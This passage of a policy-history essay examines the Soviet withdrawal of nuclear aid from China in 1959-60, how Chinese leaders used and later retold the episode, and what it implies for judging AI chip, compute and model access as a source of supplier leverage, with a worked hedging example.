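For the next few years the two parties argued over self-reliance largely in private. At a meeting of 81 communist parties in Moscow in November 1960, three months after the last nuclear specialists left China, the Soviet leaders wanted a joint statement condemning "going it alone". The Chinese delegation saw this as an attack on any socialist country that relied mainly on itself, and claimed that it got the passage removed. The Soviet party put a similar criticism into its own program the following year.

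Nuclear weapons brought the dispute into the open in the summer of 1963, as the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain completed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On 22 July, China's official news agency accused Washington of exploiting Chinese-Soviet differences to stop China from becoming a nuclear power, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. Ten days later the Chinese government revealed the 1957 accord and the Soviet refusal to supply the sample bomb.

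The Chinese government disclosed the secret to discredit the treaty. It wanted to show that Moscow had been sacrificing China's bomb to please the Americans since 1959. In its statement, part of which Clemens reproduces, it called the refusal a "presentation gift" for Khrushchev's visit to Eisenhower that September. The refusal is unlikely to have been such a gift, because Eisenhower did not invite Khrushchev until July, after the Soviet letter had reached Beijing. The broader accusation is better supported, since the Soviet leaders had given the test-ban talks as their reason for refusing.

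The Chinese government was more reliable on what had happened than on why. Clemens doubted that the two sides could have signed the accord on 15 October 1957, because a large delegation of Chinese scientists arrived in Moscow only three days later. Archival research has since confirmed the date and the promise of a sample bomb. When Moscow responded on 21 August, it accused Beijing of publishing and distorting classified information about the defenses of the socialist countries. It did not specifically deny the accord, and by complaining of a leak it more or less admitted that Beijing had disclosed real secrets.

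Soviet officials had a stronger reply on the treaty itself. The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963), issued on 21 September, pointed out that Mao had signed a manifesto in Moscow in 1957 calling for an immediate end to nuclear tests, and that the Chinese delegation had signed a similar demand in 1960. It added that more than 90 states had already joined the treaty. China had indeed reversed its position. But in 1957 it expected Soviet help to build a bomb, and in 1963 it was about a year from testing its own, so a test ban would now have harmed its interests much more.

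On 6 September *People's Daily* and the party journal *Red Flag* published the Chinese party's full history of the quarrel, "The Origin and Development of the Differences", which appears in Foreign Languages Press' *Documents of the CPC Great Debate Vol. II* (2022). The long essay traces the trouble to February 1956, when Khrushchev attacked Stalin's record at a Soviet party congress. It treats the withheld bomb and the recall as later consequences of this ideological error and gives each only a few sentences. It describes the withholding of the bomb as a favor to Eisenhower and the recall as part of an attempt to make the Chinese party give up its principles.

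### Checking the figures

In that essay the party said only that Moscow, in recalling its experts, had torn up "hundreds of agreements and contracts". Three months later, a *People's Daily* editorial of 4 December 1963, which Taiwan Today quotes, said that Moscow had withdrawn 1,390 experts, torn up 343 contracts and supplementary provisions concerning the experts, and canceled 257 items of scientific and technical cooperation. The party repeated all three figures in a letter to Moscow of 29 February 1964, which it made public that May. The English text is in Foreign Languages Press' *Seven Letters Exchanged Between The Central Committees* (1964).

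The two Chinese texts agree that the 343 contracts concerned experts, not factories, and that the 257 cooperation projects were a separate category. Adding the two numbers to get 600 canceled contracts goes beyond the original claim. The experts worked in more than 250 enterprises and institutions in the economy, defense, culture, education and research, so not all of them worked on weapons.

The figure of 1,390 is credible because Khrushchev, who had no interest in helping China's case, told the East German leaders in 1960 that about 1,500 Soviet specialists were working in China. There is no comparable Soviet figure for the contracts. Beijing did not publish a list of the contracts with the letter, so a reader cannot tell how many were important or how many had nearly run out. The same party repeated the same numbers in 1964, which does not make them more credible.

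The damage is harder to judge from these texts. In the letter, the Chinese leaders wrote that the recall had upset the national economic plan and caused "enormous losses", and that Moscow had taken advantage of serious natural disasters. The nuclear and steel records show that many projects did stop. But China was then suffering a famine caused largely by the Great Leap Forward, and the party had an obvious interest in blaming the weather and Khrushchev, since it could not have admitted its own share of the blame without criticizing Mao.

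### What each side left out

In its 1963 account, the Chinese party accused Moscow of making "unreasonable demands designed to bring China under Soviet military control" in 1958, and of breaking the nuclear accord in June 1959, not long after China refused them. In 1965, Clemens could only collect guesses about the demands, including a joint naval command and shared air defenses. They almost certainly concerned the radio station and the fleet. The party did not mention that both disputes had grown out of Chinese requests, or that Khrushchev had disowned the fleet proposal.

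It also omitted the shelling of Jinmen and the Sidewinder affair, two of the main reasons historians give for Khrushchev's change of mind. Without them, it reads as if Moscow punished China simply for defending its sovereignty.

In the 1964 letter, the Chinese leaders thanked the Soviet people for aid that had helped lay the foundations of China's industry, and they praised the Soviet experts as hard-working. But they traced this aid to Stalin, although Khrushchev had sent the reactor, the missiles and the enrichment equipment. They also insisted that China had paid for what it received in goods, gold or foreign currency, often above world market prices. By their count, China had sent the Soviet Union food worth 2,100 million new rubles by the end of 1962, along with minerals and metals worth more than 1,400 million. The minerals and metals included 100,000 tons of lithium concentrates and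 other materials useful for rockets and nuclear weapons.

The claim about payment is largely right, at least for the industrial projects, none of which was a grant. Moscow replied with its own totals, such as more than 24,000 sets of scientific and technical documents handed over between 1954 and 1963. Both sides could be telling the truth, since China had paid heavily for things that no other country would have sold it. Soviet writers also left things out, boasting about the quantity of aid without answering the complaint that Moscow had broken a specific promise and removed its specialists from unfinished projects.

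### What self-reliance allowed

The 1964 letter is angry, but it shows that China still wanted to trade and was not trying to do without imports. China had proposed to import goods worth 220 million new rubles from the Soviet Union that year and to export goods worth 420 million. The Chinese leaders complained that Moscow was holding back products China badly needed while pressing it to take others it did not want.

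They also explained what they meant by an independent economy. In their view, Moscow used the idea of a division of labor among socialist countries to keep the poorer ones growing crops and supplying raw materials, and to turn the more industrial ones into workshops for Soviet factories. Self-reliance meant a country's right to build its own broad industrial base and choose what to buy, and it was compatible with using a great deal of foreign machinery.

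Moscow had recently offered to send experts again, and the Chinese leaders refused. "To be frank, the Chinese people cannot trust you," they wrote. They accused Moscow of using experts as "an instrument for exerting political pressure" and made the same charge about trade, but they rejected only the experts outright.

### Did the withdrawal harden the doctrine?

Shen and Xia conclude that the end of Soviet aid did not weaken Mao's determination to make China an independent nuclear power and may even have strengthened it. The dates support the first part of this conclusion, since the doctrine of self-reliance predated the Soviet withdrawal. By June 1959 the party had been preaching it for more than fourteen years, and Mao had already ranked foreign aid second to China's own efforts.

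It is harder to show that the withdrawal strengthened the doctrine of self-reliance. Before 1959, Chinese officials had emphasized self-reliance when Moscow offered too little, as in 1956, or when they felt unusually confident, as in 1958. When Moscow offered a great deal in 1957, they set the doctrine aside and signed an agreement. After 1960 there was no more Soviet nuclear aid to accept, so China had to rely on itself whatever its leaders believed. Their praise of self-reliance in those years is therefore weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

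The party's writing about allies did change. In 1945 Mao warned against depending on foreign powers, especially the United States, but he counted the Soviet Union as a friend. In July 1958 he voiced his suspicion of Moscow privately to the Soviet ambassador. In 1963 and 1964 the party told its members and the world that a friendly socialist state had used technical help to put pressure on China. The recall of Soviet experts gave the party an easily understood example with specific dates and numbers. That explains why the episode became useful in propaganda, but it doesn't establish that the leaders themselves had been less suspicious before.

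China's refusal of experts in 1964 is the best evidence that its position on self-reliance had hardened, because the Soviet Union was offering to send them. Seven years earlier Nie had gone to Moscow to ask for specialists, but now China declined them while continuing to ask for goods. The evidence is imperfect, because the offer came during a bitter public argument, when accepting it would have been embarrassing, and Chinese engineers had by then taken over much of the Soviet specialists' work. Chinese leaders also left open the possibility of future exchanges. They wrote that socialist countries could exchange experts again if no government canceled an agreement on its own, and if any that did so paid compensation for the losses.

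## How Chinese leaders and experts use the episode today

In 1963 and 1964 Chinese leaders told the story of the Soviet withdrawal to win an argument with Moscow. That argument ended long ago, and China and Russia are now close partners. Chinese institutions still commemorate the weapons programs, mostly by celebrating what Chinese scientists built. Many accounts leave out the Soviet specialists' help and their departure.

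### The 1999 honors

On 18 September 1999, two weeks before the People's Republic turned fifty, the party and government gave medals to 23 scientists and engineers for their work on "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programs that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and the satellite it launched in 1970. Wang Gong (2025), in *Formation Process and Contemporary Value of "Two Bombs and One Satellite" Spirit*, writes that Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, used the ceremony to define the programs' "spirit" as patriotism, selfless dedication, self-reliance, hard work, cooperation and the courage to aim high. The party later included this spirit in the first group on its official list of spirits for members to emulate.

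One of Wang Gong's sources is a memoir of the programs by Zhang Jinfu, a former leader of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which *People's Daily* printed on 6 May 1999. Just afterward, and four months before the ceremony, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The party newspaper was therefore reviving the story before the bombing, which suggests that the honors were not simply a response to it. The bombing may still have given the story more force. *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin, Volume II* (Jiang 2012) includes his remarks of 8, 9 and 11 May under a title calling for unity against foreign aggression, but not the September speech.

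Most of the 23 had studied in the West, and much of the official story is about their decision to come home. Wang Gong counts 1,536 senior intellectuals who returned from Western countries in the first six years of the People's Republic, two-thirds of them from the United States. This version credits China's success to talented people who gave up comfortable careers abroad, and it can be told without mentioning that the Soviet Union withdrew its aid.

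### How the story is retold

The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a Two Bombs, One Satellite museum on its campus outside Beijing in 2015. The Qian Xuesen Library in Shanghai, named after the rocket scientist, says in an introduction to the programs that China relied entirely on its own strength. The introduction's account of the scientists' work does not mention the Soviet reactor, the plant at Lanzhou or the missile instructors.

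Officials have also used the programs in a campaign to promote the "spirit of scientists". In the preface to a book for this campaign, the Scientists' Spirit Series Editorial Group (2023) describes the Two Bombs, One Satellite program and human spaceflight as spiritual monuments. The preface presents them as examples of patriotism and sacrifice without mentioning the Soviet Union.

Some official accounts do mention the withdrawal. *Science and Technology Daily* (2019) said on National Day that the Soviet Union had stopped its aid and withdrawn many experts in the early 1960s, and that Chinese teams had nevertheless succeeded quickly and cheaply. But it also claimed that China had adopted a strategy of independent development in the mid-1950s, which is hard to reconcile with the 1957 accord. It then quoted Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s, as saying in 1988 that without the bombs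 and satellites China would not have its international standing. Deng's point was about national status, and it would hold even if Moscow had kept its promises.

Global Times' *People hail "Two Bombs, One Satellite" founders for inspiring generations* reported that a topic on the social media site Weibo marking 55 years since China's first atomic test had drawn 130 million views. Observers told the newspaper that the programs had freed China from relying on the Soviet Union for its security, by which they meant military protection rather than help from Soviet engineers.

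Details of the story can shift even when a historian tells it, as Wang Gong's article shows. Wang Gong dates Moscow's tearing up of the 1957 accord to 1959 in one passage and 1960 in another, and also writes that the break suddenly stopped the Lanzhou enrichment plant, which had not yet started production. The article is more informative about the porous barriers that the plant's enrichment machines needed and China had not learned to make. Deliveries of the barriers stopped when the Soviet engineers left, and the machines were of little use until the metallurgist Wu Ziliang and his colleagues worked out how to make them.

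Wang Gong also retells a well-known exchange from 1971. The physicist Chen-Ning Yang, visiting from the United States, asked his old friend Deng Jiaxian, one of the bomb's designers, whether any Americans had worked on it. Deng consulted his superiors and replied that none had. The answer was correct, but it did not address the Soviet lectures of 1958 because Yang had asked about Americans.

### Xi Jinping on core technologies

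Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, regularly warns that China must master "core technologies", meaning those that other products and industries depend on. He was giving this warning well before the current dispute over AI chips. The table includes three early remarks from *Excerpts from Xi Jinping's Important Remarks on Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2023), a collection compiled by a municipal science office. The April 2018 entry comes from DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018), and the next from *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), a translation of a 2018 speech. The last two come from *Chongqing Daily* (2021) and *Forge Ahead Toward the Grand Goal of Building a Science and Technology Power* (Xi, 2025).

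| Passage | Names the Soviet withdrawal? | Names the later success? | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013, to scientists in the national advisory body | No | Yes | China can concentrate its resources on large projects, and others won't sell it core technology |
| November 2013, to the Central Committee, on missed opportunities | No | No | Imperial isolation, foreign invasion and the Cultural Revolution held China back |
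| December 2013, instruction on operating systems | No | Yes | China must stop depending on others for key information technology |
| April 2018, visit to technology companies, as DigiChina describes it | No | Yes, as Cold War achievements in isolation | China should rely on itself |
| May 2018, to the science academies, on core technologies | No | No | Others may refuse to supply what China needs |
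| May 2021, to the academies, on the history of science policy | No | No | The party has always valued science |
| June 2024, opening of a speech to the academies | No | No | Recent progress in space, chips, AI and other fields |

Xi does not mention the withdrawal in these passages, though they were natural places to bring it up. They come from longer texts, and he may have mentioned it elsewhere. In May 2021 he gave a short history of the party's science policy that went straight from the 1950s call to "march toward science" to the reforms after Mao. In November 2013 he listed historical events that had made China miss its chance to modernize. He blamed the Qing dynasty for closing the country to the world, which is closer to a warning against too little foreign contact than too much.

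Xi's stated reason for expecting refusals also differs from the lesson of 1959. In March 2013 he said that everyone had wanted to sell China technology when it was weak, but that nobody wanted to any longer because they feared China would grow stronger. In 1959 China was weak, and an ally refused it a weapon. Someone reasoning from that episode would be unlikely to say that foreigners were eager to sell to China when it was weak.

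Xi also has more economic reasons. In September 2013 he described a vicious circle in which China imported technology, fell behind and had to import again. In February 2015, while visiting an optics institute in Xi'an, he said China could not get core technology by begging for it, according to the state media website Huanqiu. The steel plants that received Soviet machines without training had a similar problem, but Xi was speaking about China's experience since the 1980s.

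Recent statements on AI continue this line. Xi called for self-reliance in AI and a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software at a Politburo study session in April 2025, according to the official summary. The summary mentions neither the Soviet withdrawal nor the bomb. In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that call for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and several other fields. That passage gives no historical reason for the effort.

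### Does anyone cite 1960 when judging an AI offer?

In commentary, interviews and expert surveys from 2025 and 2026, no Chinese official or specialist is known to have cited the 1959–60 withdrawal when judging an offer of AI chips, compute or models. This is only weak evidence that nobody makes the comparison, because Chinese-language discussion of AI is vast and officials and companies rarely publish their deliberations. But the episode is at least not a standard reference in the way that American sanctions are.

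Jiao Zhengshan and Sun Lie's *Asymmetric Catch-up in Strategic Battlefields* (2025) comes closest to connecting the episode with AI. Both work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, and the academy funded the study through a program that supports policy decisions. They mention the Soviet letter of June 1959 and the recall of Soviet experts, and argue that in 1958 Khrushchev's leadership tried to use nuclear weapons to threaten and control China. They also list AI among the fields in which a country must be strong to stay independent, and conclude that Chinese history proves the value of technological self-reliance.

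Jiao and Sun connect the Soviet episode to AI and present the aid as an instrument of control, but they do not consider any actual offer of AI technology. They advise China to develop its own strength in important fields, which would not rule out renting American compute in the meantime.

Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, discusses the AI contest in much more detail in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, a Guancha.cn interview from August 2026. The interview covers three American administrations, export controls, AI models and possible areas of cooperation. Cai starts with the first Trump administration's restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei and never mentions the Soviet Union.

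Cai nevertheless understands the problem of dependence well. Asked how China should work with countries such as France and Japan, Cai says that these countries fear losing their freedom to choose as models and computing power become concentrated in a few hands. Cai argues that China should offer them a way to rely less on any single source without making them dependent on China instead. An expert can reach this view from the current structure of the industry, without drawing on the Soviet withdrawal.

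Cai also doubts that foreign pressure automatically makes China stronger. Cai thinks it raises costs at first and encourages substitution later, but leads to real progress only if China also improves its basic research, applications and developer base. Otherwise companies may duplicate one another's work and settle for inferior products. The popular version of the bomb story, in which the Soviet cutoff led to a Chinese triumph, mostly overlooks this possibility.

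### Other lessons from the same history

Jiao and Sun give the Soviet Union more credit than most commemorations do. They quote Nie Rongzhen's recollection that Moscow briefly provided many of the key technologies for making nuclear weapons, and that this brought substantial progress. They also credit Soviet help for much of China's early nuclear industry. In their account, Chinese leaders took foreign aid when they could get it on acceptable terms and otherwise worked alone.

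Later in the same article they contradict this by claiming that China received no core technology from abroad and faced only obstruction. This is probably because the first passage is part of a history of the program, while the second defends the program's originality against skeptics. A policymaker who reads the first passage will conclude that foreign help is worth having, but one who reads the second may think it never was.

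Jiao and Sun also recall that some Chinese leaders wanted to suspend the nuclear program during the famine. At a meeting in the summer of 1961, defense industry officials argued for conventional weapons first, and those responsible for the economy wanted to wait until it had recovered. A participant, Li Xuge, later said their case was reasonable. So the recall did not settle, even among those who experienced it, whether self-reliance was worth the burden on a starving country.

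Other writers focus on how China organized the work. Jiang Xiaosheng (2025), in *Practice, Characteristics, and Implications of National Science and Technology System*, attributes the success of the nuclear weapons and nuclear submarine programs to national mobilization, in which industry, universities, the Academy, military institutes and local bodies worked together. Jiang, who works at a nuclear industry plant in Hunan, wants China to apply the same approach to advanced weapons and other fields today. This lesson about management would appeal to a government that wanted to catch up in AI, whether or not it feared a cutoff.

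Xi combines self-reliance with openness. In his 2018 speech to the academies, he said that "independent innovation is innovation in an open environment" and that China could not go forward behind closed doors. In 2021 he took credit for integrating China into the global innovation network (*Xi Jinping's speech on science & tech on May 28, 2021*). Such statements are easy to make, and China has obvious reasons to reassure foreign partners, but they match the older doctrine, which treated foreign help as a supplement. Someone who wanted to buy a foreign AI service could quote Xi as easily as someone who wanted to refuse it.

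### Influence or decoration

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tried to separate historical comparisons that shape a decision from those that only help to justify it to others. He studied the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965, comparing what officials told the public with what they said to one another. He found that they relied heavily on the Korean War in private, and that it helped explain the option they chose. They remembered that China had entered that war when American troops approached its border, so they escalated gradually in Vietnam to avoid provoking China again. A comparison used only to justify the war need not have affected how they fought it.

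A claim that the Soviet withdrawal shapes Chinese policy is stronger if an official made the comparison in private, where there was less need to perform, and if it came up before the decision. It is also stronger if the speaker risked something by making the comparison, for example by opposing a superior or arguing against a cheap and attractive product.

*Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology* (Nie 1960) is evidence of what Chinese leaders learned in 1960, but it cannot show whether their successors reason from the episode. Nie wrote it privately, two weeks before Moscow announced the recall. The Wilson Center's summary describes Chinese frustration at a Soviet "stranglehold" on technical data, and Xi uses a similar image today when he speaks of technologies by which others can hold China by the throat. But Nie was describing a supplier who was letting him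 down at the time.

Xi's instruction of December 2013 is a better test because it was addressed to officials and concerned a real choice. He wrote it on a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering about operating systems and similar technology. He told them to revive the spirit of Two Bombs, One Satellite, pick the right points for a breakthrough and concentrate resources on them. This suggests that the weapons programs influence how he thinks such projects should work. But he used their success as a model for organizing research and explained the danger by pointing to China's existing dependence on others, and neither part of the argument relied on the Soviet withdrawal.

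The commemorations and the historians' articles are much weaker evidence. They are public, and most appeared long after China had adopted self-reliance in technology. Endorsing an official story also carried no obvious risk, while using the same history to argue for more dependence on foreign suppliers would have been bolder.

Xi's silence about the withdrawal is ambiguous too. He may have the episode in mind but avoid mentioning it, because reminding the public that Moscow once abandoned China could embarrass a government that wants good relations with Russia. A state newspaper discussed the withdrawal in 2019 and academy historians did so in 2025, so the subject is not forbidden, but a leader's words carry more diplomatic weight than theirs.

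The episode could also influence Chinese leaders and experts through the people and institutions it shaped, even if no one consciously compares it with the present. In 1986, four veterans of the weapons and satellite programs persuaded Deng to start the 863 Program, a national plan for high technology. In 1997, three veterans proposed exploring the moon. These veterans had spent their careers in organizations that grew quickly because Soviet help had ended, and they trained many of their successors. If the episode matters in this way, searching speeches for references to 1960 will miss most of its influence.

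### More recent shocks

A rival explanation is that Chinese officials fear dependence because of much more recent actions by Western governments. After the killings in Beijing in June 1989, the United States and European governments stopped selling arms to China. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship and found none. A crisis over Taiwan followed in 1995–96, and then the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

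The historians Jiao and Sun provide the best support for this explanation. They know the Soviet story in detail and want readers to learn from it. Yet they attribute China's decision to build Beidou, its own satellite navigation system, to the *Yinhe* incident, the Taiwan crisis and the embassy bombing, all in the 1990s, rather than to the memory of 1960. They write that all three events were connected with China's weakness in satellite navigation and led directly to the first Beidou satellites. A ship or missile that navigates by another country's satellites depends on a signal that the other country controls, much as a company that uses an online AI model depends on the model's owner.

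Xi has said that the builders of the Beidou satellite navigation system carried forward the spirit of Two Bombs, One Satellite. Leaders may have decided that they needed their own system because of recent confrontations, and may have believed they could build it because the earlier bomb and satellite program had succeeded.

In the spring of 2018 the United States banned American companies from selling parts and software to ZTE, a large Chinese telecommunications company. The ban halted ZTE's operations and showed how much damage China's technological weaknesses could do. In his May speech, soon afterward, Xi listed advanced chips and basic software among those weaknesses. Epoch Times' *Xi Jinping Calls for China's Tech Self-Reliance Amid ZTE Troubles* (2018) connected the speech to the ban, but Epoch Times is strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party and relied mainly on the timing.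 DigiChina also places Xi's April remarks in the context of the growing dispute with Washington.

But Xi cannot have gotten the idea from the ZTE ban, because he had been saying since 2013 that China could not buy core technology. At that time he complained that other countries were restricting even fairly ordinary technology imports. The ban probably made his warning more urgent and easier for companies to believe. Western restrictions also predate the Soviet withdrawal. Wang Gong begins his account of self-reliance with the committee that Western governments formed in 1949 to limit exports to communist countries, and the special China committee they added in 1952.

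Chinese reactions to AI offers from a friendly country that has never sanctioned China should distinguish these explanations better than reactions to American offers. Someone who remembers 1960 and someone who remembers only ZTE would both be wary of an American company. But the Soviet withdrawal is a reason to worry that even an ally may withdraw, while the American restrictions are mainly a reason to be wary of a rival. If Chinese officials insisted on a costly domestic alternative to a friend's AI service, and cited 1960 in private to argue for it, that would be strong evidence that the Soviet withdrawal still influences their decisions.

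## When access to chips or models gives the supplier leverage

Economists and political scientists have a general account of how dependence gives one state power over another. This account helps show when memory of the Soviet withdrawal could change a decision about AI access.

### Dependence as bargaining power

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) in response to Nazi Germany's use of trade to dominate central Europe. A large country that can stop trading with a small one can demand political concessions, especially if the small country would struggle to find another partner. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, sums this up as "linkage is leverage", meaning that the supplier gains leverage by linking something the other side needs to something it would otherwise refuse.

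Economists who study contracts between companies call a related danger the hold-up problem. Suppose a company rewrites its software to work with one supplier's AI model. Before the rewrite it could choose among several suppliers, but afterwards switching would mean paying for another rewrite, so the supplier can raise its price by nearly that much. A company that foresees this may turn down a deal that would have benefited both sides, or insist on a long contract. A government has the same problem but cannot rely on a contract, since no court can make a powerful state keep supplying a rival.

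In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument from pairs of trading partners to whole networks. Payments, data and components often pass through a few central points, and a government that controls one of them can watch what others are doing or shut them out. Farrell and Newman called this "weaponized interdependence". Advanced chips are an example. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for today, American dominance in design software and chipmaking equipment lets Washington affect what Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can sell to China.

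Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put the idea in mathematical form. A buyer can accept the supplier's demands and keep access, or refuse them and lose it. It will accept any demand that costs less than losing access would. In simplified form:

leverage = value of access − value of the fallback

A supplier can therefore gain leverage by making access better or the fallback worse, and sometimes one policy does both. Clayton and colleagues point out that a dominant country may subsidize its exports because low prices make foreign buyers more dependent on them. So a low price for AI access is poor evidence that the seller has good intentions.

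In the model, the supplier does best by demanding so much that the buyer ends up no better off than if it had lost access. In both cases, the buyer is left with the value of its fallback. The recall of 1960 is therefore a reason to maintain a good fallback, even though it came with no demands.

### A worked example

Suppose a foreign supplier offers a country AI access worth 100, in invented units. If the country refuses and builds everything at home, it nets 50. If it accepts and neglects its own industry, it gets 100 while access lasts but only 20 if the supplier withdraws it. The supplier's leverage is the difference, 80.

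The country can also hedge by giving up 15 in value to maintain a domestic alternative. If access comes with training for local engineers, the fallback is worth 70. If local engineers learn nothing from it and it draws customers away from domestic suppliers, the fallback is worth 50.

Let q be the chance that the supplier extracts all it can. On average, the country loses q times the supplier's leverage, so the expected payoffs are:

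- accepting without hedging: 100 − 80q
- hedging, with training: 85 − 30q
- hedging, without training: 85 − 50q
- refusing: 50

| Chance of full extraction (q) | Accept without hedging | Hedge, with training | Hedge, without training | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85 | 85 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 76 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 44 | 64 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 55 | 35 | 50 |

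With training, hedging is better than plain acceptance when q is above 0.3. Hedging raises the fallback from 20 to 70 but takes 15 off the payoff, and a 0.3 chance of needing the extra 50 is worth exactly 15. Refusal is never the best choice, because even a country certain of exploitation would get 55 by hedging.

Without training, hedging raises the fallback by only 30, so accepting without hedging is best until q reaches 0.5. Hedging is best from 0.5 to 0.7, and refusing is best above 0.7. If the worst happens, the hedging country has a fallback worth 50, minus 15 for hedging, which leaves 35. It would have done better to keep the foreign supplier out and let its own companies keep their customers.

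Different numbers would change these thresholds. But in any version of the example, refusing access can be better than hedging only if hedging would leave the country worse off after a cutoff than if it had never accepted access. That depends largely on what the country learns before the cutoff.

Memory of the Soviet withdrawal could affect the decision by changing an official's estimate of q. An official who puts q at 0.2 should accept without hedging. If remembering what happened in 1960 leads that official to raise the estimate to 0.6, hedging becomes the best choice, with or without training. But an official who already puts q at 0.6 because of American export controls would hedge anyway, so the memory would not change the decision.

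The way people remember Project 596 can also lead them to overvalue refusal. In the popular version, China did better once it was alone, and someone who believes this might think that building at home nets 70 instead of 50. Refusing would then be better than hedging whenever q is above 0.5, even if access came with training. The nuclear record gives little support for that higher estimate.

In the example q is fixed, but a supplier who could extract more would presumably be more tempted to try. Hedging reduces what the supplier could extract, so it probably lowers q too, which would make hedging somewhat more attractive than it looks in the table.

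### When a threat wins concessions

The supplier's leverage is the most it could extract from the buyer, and it may get much less. A threat to cut off access works only if the buyer believes that the supplier will carry it out if the buyer refuses and will leave access alone if the buyer complies. A supplier that has just cut someone off without saying what concession would have prevented it will find it hard to convince the buyer that complying will protect its access.

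Carrying out the threat also hurts the supplier's own companies. Frieden argues that sanctions are credible only if the government imposing them can withstand pressure from the people who will lose money. American chip and cloud companies, which lobby the government, would lose a large market.

Frieden's other main condition is that the loss should fall on those who can make the concession. If a country's military is blocking a deal, threatening the civilian economy may achieve little, but making military aid conditional on the deal might work. Similarly, cutting off a Chinese internet company's chips would hurt its engineers and shareholders, who have no say over policy on Taiwan. Officials responsible for China's own chip industry might even welcome the cutoff, since it would bring that industry more customers.

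China can also threaten in return. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, which the American defense industry depends on. A supplier that expects retaliation will use its leverage less often, so q is lower for China than it would be for a small country with nothing to withhold.

Leverage also tends to decline with time. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that targeted states adapt and the coalition against them weakens. Frieden cites polyurethane and methadone as substitutes that Nazi Germany developed for rubber and opium.

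### Which access a supplier can take back

The table lists the main forms of AI access, starting with the easiest to withdraw.

| Form | What the supplier can end | What the buyer keeps | What the buyer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online model | All use, at once | Past answers and its own software | How to use AI and build products on it |
| Rented compute | All use, at once | Models it has trained and stored elsewhere | How to train and run large models |
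| Purchased chips | Future sales, repairs and updates | Chips already delivered | How to train models and run data centers, but not how to make chips |
| Open-weight model | Future versions | The model itself | How to run and adapt a model, but usually not how to train one like it |

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the US Commerce Department, contrasts chips with rented compute. It notes that a cloud provider can also monitor its customers, because its ordinary billing records show how much compute each one uses. Exporters had no comparable way to monitor the chips they had sold. The submission also mentions research on controls built into chips. If those controls worked, a purchased chip could become almost as revocable as a rented one, and a buyer who suspected a hidden control might already treat it that way.

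A supplier can also have leverage over equipment the buyer already owns. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, American officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict staff from two equipment makers, Tokyo Electron and ASML, from maintaining the companies' machines in Chinese factories. A buyer that cannot repair its equipment or make the parts is in much the same position as China was with the Soviet enrichment machines at Lanzhou.

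Access that is easy to withdraw can still teach the recipient a lot. A company that trains its own model on rented compute practises one of the most valuable skills in the industry, and it can copy the finished model to its own computers before the rental ends. Using an online model teaches a company less about training, although the model's answers have some value as data. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that developers need powerful models to generate large amounts of good artificial training data. A supplier that cared only about leverage would therefore sell answers from a finished model rather than rent out its compute.

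Open-weight models give the supplier the least control, but they do not make the buyer independent. Dennis and colleagues point out that developers rarely publish everything another company would need to repeat the training. The buyer also needs chips to run the model, and may still depend on a foreign supplier for them.

### What an offer is worth to a country close behind

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. Access to a leading American model would therefore give Chinese users a capability that their own companies could expect to offer before long, and losing that access would set them back by about as long.

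Suppose that in the worked example access is still worth 100, but refusing nets 85 because domestic models are nearly as good, and accepting without hedging leaves a fallback of 70. The offer then adds at most 15, and the supplier's leverage is only 30. Accepting is worth 100 − 30q, which is better than refusing until q reaches 0.5. Spending 15 on a hedge would make no sense, since the country could do at least as well by refusing.

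A lead of a few months could still be very valuable in some fields, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. A small gap could also widen if leading models speed up work on their successors. If many Chinese companies switched to American models, domestic developers would lose revenue and might fall further behind, which would lower the fallback below 70.

The gap in compute is far larger. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that in 2026 China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States owns. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, cites reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips that year, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors would produce.

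King estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could increase China's supply by more than 60 percent. If China owns about 5 percent as much compute as the United States, a 60 percent increase equals only about 3 percent of the American total. Access to that compute would be worth a great deal to China, and the United States would lose little by offering or withdrawing it. That gives the United States far more leverage from compute than from models.

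Access to chips and access to models are also connected. Bresnick notes that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trained a prominent model on chips from the American company Nvidia. If China's models are only months behind partly because its companies can use American chips, those models would be a weaker fallback in a dispute that cut off both American chips and American models.

### Proposals to share AI or rent it out

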